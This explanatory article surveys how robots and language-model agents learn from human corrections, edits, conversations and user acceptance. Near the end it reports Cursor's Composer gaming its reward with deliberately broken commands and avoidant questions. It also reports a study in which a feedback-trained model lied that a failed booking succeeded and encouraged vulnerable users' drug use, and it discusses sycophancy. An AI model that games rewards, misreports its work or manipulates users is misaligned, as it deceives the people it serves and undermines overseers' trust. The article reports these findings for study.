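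A real fleet has since reached six robots per person. In Zhai, Zhang and colleagues' *HELP* (2026), two people ran twelve robots. One sat at the remote controls and only took over when called. The other still had to watch the robots, but could cover all twelve by walking among them, calling for takeovers and resetting the scenes, often to situations in which the robots tended to fail. Success rates reached 80 to 95 per cent on four tasks, and the robots completed tasks 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before. Software also cut the idle and harmful stretches out of the robots' own recordings. Adding the remaining stretches to the training made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large for the same amount of human recovery data. Sharing experience can also help a larger fleet learn better. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, success rates generally rose with the number of robots.

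### UniIntervene: stepping in when progress stalls

The *Q-OIL* study found that people tend to take over when progress levels off or reverses. In June 2026, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, gave this job to software. They first train a value model on recorded successes and failures, so that V rises from 0 at the start of a successful attempt to 1 at its end. While the robot practises with HIL-SERL, the software compares recent progress with an expected gain of 0.005 per step, the average pace of an attempt that takes 200 steps:

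risk = (1 − V) × (d₀ + 0.9·d₁ + 0.9²·d₂ + … + 0.9⁷·d₇)

Each d is 0.005 minus the change in value at one of the last eight steps, and d₀ is for the most recent step. A network learns to predict this risk, and the software intervenes when the predicted risk is above 0.

Suppose V is now 0.3. The risk is 0.10 if V has fallen by 0.02 at each of the last eight steps, about 0.02 if it has stayed flat, and −0.02 if it has risen by 0.01 at each step. In the last case, the software leaves the robot alone. A single drop of 0.01 after seven rises of 0.01 still leaves the risk just below zero, so a brief setback doesn't necessarily trigger a recovery.

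To recover, the software searches a memory of past trouble for the situation that looks most like the current one. Each entry includes a better position the robot reached later in the same attempt, and a second policy steers the arm towards the position in the matching entry. A person can still take over if this fails.

Across five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, the average success rate was 88 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for HIL-SERL alone. People controlled the arm for 14.6 per cent of training steps, compared with 34.3 per cent. With 20 tests per task, the difference in success could be due to chance, but human control fell on all five tasks. The share of steps under human control doesn't include the earlier work of recording previous attempts at the same tasks, which the value model and the memory both depend on. The researchers extracted between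 about 3,600 and 41,000 candidate recovery segments per task and kept 120 to 240.

### UniIntervene++: when to help, how, and when to stop

UniIntervene's value model and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot learns, so they may not suit a robot that has improved. *UniIntervene++*, published by the same group in October 2026, adds a scheduler that learns along with the robot and repeatedly chooses which of three controllers moves the arm. The first is the policy the robot is learning. The second, trajectory correction, steers the gripper back to a point on a successful demonstration. The third, CodePolicy, is a program for the task that combines movements and gripper commands, using estimates of where the objects are.

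The scheduler learns a value for each choice. Its reward is the task reward minus two penalties, one for using either form of assistance and one for the time a controller takes. Suppose CodePolicy would complete the task 80 per cent of the time, the assistance penalty is 0.1, and the time penalties are equal and can be ignored. CodePolicy then has a value of 0.7. A beginner policy that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a value of 0.3, so CodePolicy takes over. Once that policy improves to 75 per cent, its value exceeds CodePolicy's and it keeps control.

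The system sets aside periods in which the policy must work without assistance, because a scheduler that always called CodePolicy could not detect that the policy had improved. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. These periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter when the policy strays too far. When assistance takes over, the system adds the resulting movements to the demonstration buffer, and the policy learns from them as it would from a person's corrections in HIL-SERL.

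As the robot learned to move a ring from one place to another, the share of time its own policy was in control rose from 36 to 91 per cent, and its success rate without assistance rose from 0 to 88 per cent. The table compares the system with HIL-SERL on all five tasks. In the table, "human control" means the intervention rate.

| Task | HIL-SERL, success | HIL-SERL, human control | UniIntervene++, success | UniIntervene++, human control |
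|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer ring | 83.3% | 39.2% | 88.3% | 0.30% |
| Insert tube | 85.0% | 39.7% | 91.7% | 2.58% |
| Insert USB plug | 90.0% | 51.7% | 96.7% | 0.96% |
| Wipe whiteboard | 85.0% | 63.1% | 86.7% | 0.01% |
| Fold towel | 75.0% | 76.6% | 85.0% | 0.00% |
| Average | 83.7% | 54.0% | 89.7% | 0.77% |

The original UniIntervene averaged 83.7 per cent success with 18.8 per cent human control. AutoSERL, which Liu, Yu and colleagues built around a single demonstration, averaged 73.7 per cent success with 14.3 per cent human control.

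### What the 0.77 per cent leaves out

With UniIntervene++, the robot needed about as much help as with HIL-SERL, but nearly all of it came from software. Software or a person controlled the arm for 56 per cent of the training steps with UniIntervene++, while people controlled it for 54 per cent with HIL-SERL.

Most of that software's usefulness came from CodePolicy, which encoded roughly how to do each task. When the researchers removed it, the robot never succeeded on the ring and towel tasks, whereas removing trajectory correction still left success rates of 50 and 47 per cent. Learning when to help made a smaller difference. The learned scheduler reached 88 and 85 per cent, compared with 75 and 80 per cent for choosing between the controllers at random with fixed probabilities. None of the tests ran CodePolicy by itself, so they do not show how far the trained policy surpassed it.

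Each new task therefore needs a suitable program, a way to estimate the positions of the objects, and demonstrations. People have to prepare these before training begins, but neither this work nor resetting the scene between attempts counts as human control.

Someone also has to be ready to stop the arm. Ring transfer took the longest to learn, at 131 minutes of robot time. At an intervention rate of 0.30 per cent, a person would control the arm for about 24 seconds of that, compared with about 51 minutes at HIL-SERL's rate. This saves a lot of effort, but a person who must stand by for safety still has to be there for all 131 minutes. The takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the policy was most likely to do something unsafe, so the person might be able to leave partway through, but the experiments did not test this.

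For a single robot learning a single task, preparing the program could easily take longer than the 51 minutes it saves. The method makes more sense when many robots need the same program, or when the program's parts work for several tasks.

The figure for HIL-SERL also depends on how its operators choose to work. The June paper from the same group reported 30.5 per cent human control for HIL-SERL on the whiteboard task, and the October paper reported 63.1 per cent. On the tube task the figure rose from 30.2 to 39.7 per cent. UniIntervene's figures for the two tasks were identical in both papers. Such differences are too small to account for all of the reduction to 0.77 per cent, but the exact ratio between the two methods means little.

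Other evidence suggests that software is better at detecting trouble than at correcting it. When Deng and colleagues removed the memory from UniIntervene, its trigger stayed just as accurate, but average success on two tasks fell from 95 to 85 per cent. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a general-purpose AI model supervises a separate robot policy without a program for each task. In one set of trials, after the supervisor intervened, the system recovered from only 11 of 35 failed attempts at a step. The supervisor also intervened in all 11 cases where the robot failed at a task it could complete alone. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second try. In another case, the supervisor may have raised a false alarm, directing the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn.

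### Correcting a mistake before it happens

A person watching a robot usually sees a mistake only once it has begun, so the correction includes recovering from it. A policy that copies such corrections may learn to back away and try again when nothing is wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a headset that shows the operator the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement, drawn in the space around the robot. The operator can see where the robot is about to go and take over before it gets there, without the robot asking for help.

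During a takeover, the software keeps calculating and displaying what the policy would do, and the operator hands back control when the plan looks right again. The software pairs each rejected plan with the movement the robot made from the same position. Training then makes the policy favour that movement over the rejected plan, much as *OHP-RL* does for single actions. The researchers call the method PHIL, for Proactive Human-in-the-Loop.

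PHIL outperformed HG-DAgger on real tasks such as folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. Each method had five attempts with corrections per condition. With a small policy trained from demonstrations, average success was 70.3 per cent for PHIL and 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger. With a pre-trained VLA, the averages were 76.9 and 57.8 per cent. Early corrections also prevented most unnecessary recovery movements. In 120 successful attempts, policies that had copied late corrections made 214 of these movements, while policies that had copied early corrections made 21.

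The preview and the comparisons seem to depend on each other. The table shows success rates in 25 tests per task, using the small policy and few demonstrations. Mixed corrections came from three attempts without the preview and two with it.

| Training method and corrections | Pick up banana | Fold towel | Cook carrot | Put lemon in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
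| Copying, early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Copying, mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Comparisons, late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Comparisons, early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Comparisons, mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Early corrections raised success on every task when the policy learned from comparisons, but gave no consistent advantage when it copied the corrections. Mixing early and late corrections worked best for copying but ruined learning from comparisons, so an operator who sometimes reacts late could seriously harm a policy trained with PHIL. PHIL makes better use of each correction, but it doesn't reduce the time spent watching, because the operator has to study the preview throughout every attempt.

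## Language-model agents corrected by their users

Anyone who uses a language model to draft emails or write code can train it, whereas a robot's trainer usually works for the people building the robot. A developer who asks a coding agent to repair a login page may reject the result, edit it by hand, rephrase the request, or interrupt halfway and tell the agent to leave the database alone. Robots get the same kinds of feedback, from a plain "bad" to a takeover, but the developer gives it to get the page repaired, not to train the agent. The agent can also ask the developer a question before it starts.

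In passive training, a language model learns from a reward model fitted once to paid annotators' comparisons. Bai and colleagues made this process partly interactive in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). About once a week, they gave crowdworkers fresh models, collected new comparisons and trained a new model. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people judged models trained this way to be significantly better. The comparison was not quite fair, because the refreshed run had better training settings and about 20 per cent more data than the static one.

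### Learning from edits

A user who edits an agent's draft before sending it shows the agent what they wanted. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework in which the agent infers a written description of the user's preferences from past edits. The paper's algorithm, CIPHER, follows these steps for each document.

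1. The software finds the most similar past documents and the preferences it inferred from them.
2. GPT-4 merges these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and follows it when writing the draft.
3. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
4. If the edit is more than trivial, GPT-4 writes down a preference that would explain it, and the software stores this for later.

The language model itself never changes, and the user can read the stored preferences and correct them.

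Gao and colleagues measured the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace. GPT-4 also played the user, whose hidden preferences depended on the source of the document, for example bullet points for Wikipedia articles and emojis for scientific abstracts. The table shows the total edit distance over 200 documents for the best version of each method.

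| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents | 57,915 | 24,562 |
| Similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, but its drafts still needed four to five times as much editing as those written with the true preference. Applying one preference to every summary was worse than learning nothing. Three people also edited a sample of summaries and changed about twice as much in CIPHER's as in those written with the true preference. Gao and colleagues had told them which preference to apply, so even they were not editing for their own purposes.

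In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) use a user's edit as three kinds of feedback at once. The edited text is a demonstration to copy and the winner of a comparison with the draft, and the edit distance between the two is a penalty. If a hurried user corrects the date in an email but leaves its stiff tone, copying the result also teaches the model the stiff tone, whereas the comparison teaches it only that the corrected version is better. Robot researchers face the same choice when they decide whether a robot should copy a clumsy human takeover.

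Misra and colleagues prove that the best choice depends on the user, the data and the model. They therefore train a policy in each way and let the software choose among them during use, favouring policies whose outputs users have edited least on average and policies it has rarely tried. This did better than learning from one kind of feedback across a range of settings on versions of Gao and colleagues' two tasks, again with simulated users.

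### Edits the agent could not have made

Real edits, unlike those in these simulations, can include changes that the model's inputs do not support. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients, and estimates that over 45 per cent of the edited notes contain at least one such change. For example, a doctor might correctly add a laboratory result that nobody mentioned during the visit, but a model trained to imitate that edit would learn to make up laboratory results.

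Because such notes are confidential, Jeong and colleagues tested this on public hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of patients' stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match summaries that clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits helped the models cover what a clinician would include, but made their summaries less faithful to the records. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

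They then used GPT-5.5 to find and undo the unsupported edits before training. This kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. For eight patients, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. For nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the original model's.

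The filter needs access to all of the model's input, and it makes mistakes. On one model's drafts, it matched clinicians' judgements for 78 per cent of the edits they checked. A robot arm with no feature for phones has a similar problem, because the agent cannot observe the reason for the correction.

### Learning from conversations

Most chatbot users send another message instead of editing the chatbot's answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. By an automatic count, 26.5 per cent of user messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, and 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction.

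They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these conversations in two ways. When a user had given feedback, the model rewrote its answer accordingly, and training made it favour the rewrite over the original. For other requests, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst using a summary of that user's past preferences. A language model then compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers in held-out conversations.

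| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without user summaries | 47.9% |
| Reward model with user summaries | 51.3% |

More than two-thirds of the gain in each case came without the users' feedback or history. The feedback added about six points and the user summaries about three. Ten people preferred the answers of the two main trained models to the untrained model's in 73 and 74 per cent of cases, though they were judging other people's conversations.

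The model learned from messages that real users had written to ChatGPT. Jin and colleagues kept those messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's, so some complaints probably refer to faults that Llama's answers did not have. The data also stayed fixed, so this is passive training on feedback from an earlier interaction. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning while people use it.

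In a separate test of mathematical reasoning, simulated users pointed to a faulty step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, so feedback can help even when the user doesn't know the right answer.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. They show the language model the user's next message and recalculate the probability of every token in its earlier answer. The learning signal for each token is

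A = log π(token | conversation, next message) − log π(token | conversation)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains that they wanted one word. The comma after "YES" might have a probability of 0.5 without the complaint in the context and 0.05 with it. The comma's signal is then −2.3, so training makes it less likely, while "YES" stays about as likely as before. Unlike a comparison between whole answers, the complaint shows which part of the answer was wrong.

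Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one 4-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent. Three larger models gained only one to three points. The smallest model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that the method can adapt to individual users, but they tested this with simulated users.

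Written comments may also save paid experts' time. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used live comments on a model's answers to train a cheaper stand-in for the expert. Fine-tuning the stand-in on these comments recovered nearly all the benefit of direct expert supervision with as little as a twentieth of the expert data. The expert was another language model, so the study did not measure how many human hours the method would save.

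### Coding agents that ask first

An agent can avoid some corrections by asking what the user wants. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o remove most of the detail from the descriptions of 500 real software problems. Each agent tried to solve the problems with the full description, with the shortened one, and with the shortened one plus a simulated user who could answer questions. The user, also GPT-4o, had the full description and the locations of the files to change, and said it didn't know when asked about anything else.

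The agents solved up to 74 per cent more problems when their instructions required them to ask questions than when they had only the shortened description. Claude Sonnet 4 used the answers best, reaching 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent of its own.

The agents rarely asked questions when left to decide for themselves. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then gave them a random mix of full and shortened descriptions and told them that asking questions was critical to success.

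| Model | Asked when nothing was missing | Failed to ask when details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The difference in strategy may stay relevant for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and asked roughly four questions per problem, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, asked about six questions and obtained hardly any more information. Some of its questions were about details it could have found in the code.

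The simulated user answered at once and never lost patience, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may be less cooperative. A developer who has turned to other work also needs time to switch back when a question arrives, as does a person interrupted by a robot's request for help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses this by measuring which kinds of missing information affect success most and training a model to ask about those.

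### A product trained on what its users accept

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, used feedback from its customers to train two of them continually. One, Tab, suggests the programmer's next change, which they can accept with a key press. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

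0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to stay silent when the chance is below 25 per cent. The update is the same kind as in COACH, with this reward in place of the trainer's score. It needs feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version and collected responses to it every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day, so no single user had to give much feedback.

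The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The loop could produce a new version every five hours, and Cursor tested each version for faults before release. In a trial with users, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are small given the billions of tokens of use behind each cycle, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

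Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. The training software discarded attempts with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The agents in *Ambig-SWE* asked too few questions, but rewarding questions carelessly can produce an agent that asks them to avoid work.

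### Free feedback and its gaps

Collecting feedback from ordinary use takes no extra labelling time, but many conversations contain no feedback. Of about 20,000 conversations available to Kleine Buening and colleagues, roughly 6,000 ended after one answer, and those users may have been satisfied or may have given up. Users who keep writing often have a problem. In 83 per cent of WildChat user messages after the fifth turn, the user tried again and gave feedback.

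Public data on coding agents are selective in another way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions, all from developers who had published their logs or agreed to share them, so people working on confidential code are probably underrepresented.

User feedback can be mistaken, hostile or inconsistent with what the user asked earlier. When Jin and colleagues stopped filtering the rewrites for quality, the improvement on their user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filter was a reward model, so the method still depended on judgments collected beforehand.

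Users also lose time when a correction doesn't last. *SWE-chat* (2026), another collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections. *TellOnce* (2026) turns corrections into rules with a stated scope and, where possible, a check that the agent can run while it works. In tests with simulated users, agents using it followed 70.1 per cent of the applicable preferences, compared with 55.0 per cent when they had only the written rules. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) instead updates a personal agent's weights from the day's corrections while its user is away.

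Longer tasks make feedback rarer. Composer usually got a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between responses. They think the feedback will then be clearer, because the user judges a finished result. But while a developer can reject a one-line suggestion at a glance, they have to read or test code that an agent spent several hours writing before they know whether to accept it.

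### Learning to please the user

The most serious objection to this kind of training is that users reward what pleases them, which may not be true or good for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and gave low ratings when the model admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling.

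In another task, users described temptations such as drug use. When only 2 per cent of them rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to encourage those users and gave the others proper advice. An average rating or a small sample of conversations could easily miss this. The simulated users' descriptions included hints about who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, so the model could probably recognise its targets more easily than it could in real life.

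Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 shows that the risk also exists outside simulations. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, before release, and it gave more weight to a favourable user trial than to its testers' doubts. Users' approval is poor evidence against sycophancy, especially when the model has been trained on that approval. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over it even when user trials look good.

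Sycophancy also has sources other than live feedback. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt asserted, and shifted more if that person was a professor. But they mostly kept their own answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every later version gave in more often, including those trained only on example answers, before any preference training. Removing users' ratings would therefore not remove sycophancy, though it could stop them from making it worse.

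This weakness also matters for learning from follow-up messages. If a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, a model that gives in will assign its original answer a lower probability after the objection. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method would then train the model to avoid the correct answer from the start. They found their signal robust to irrelevant follow-up messages, but a mistaken correction is relevant, and the model may well accept it.

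One response is to limit what preference training can change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) looks for the policy closest to the one ordinary training would produce, while requiring that it agree with users' stated views no more than before. Another is to keep the model fixed and store what the agent learns as text, as CIPHER and *TellOnce* do. A user can then see that the agent has recorded "prefers agreement" and delete that entry.

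Developers can also reward what people do with an answer instead of how they rate it. Jackson and colleagues argue that people with work to finish are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each trick the agent finds becomes a bug report. This applies only to tricks that somebody notices. Code can remain in a project because nobody has found the fault in it, and the user with the imaginary ticket was satisfied at the end of the conversation. Feedback from the day of the flight would have exposed the lie, but the model could not have learned from it until then.
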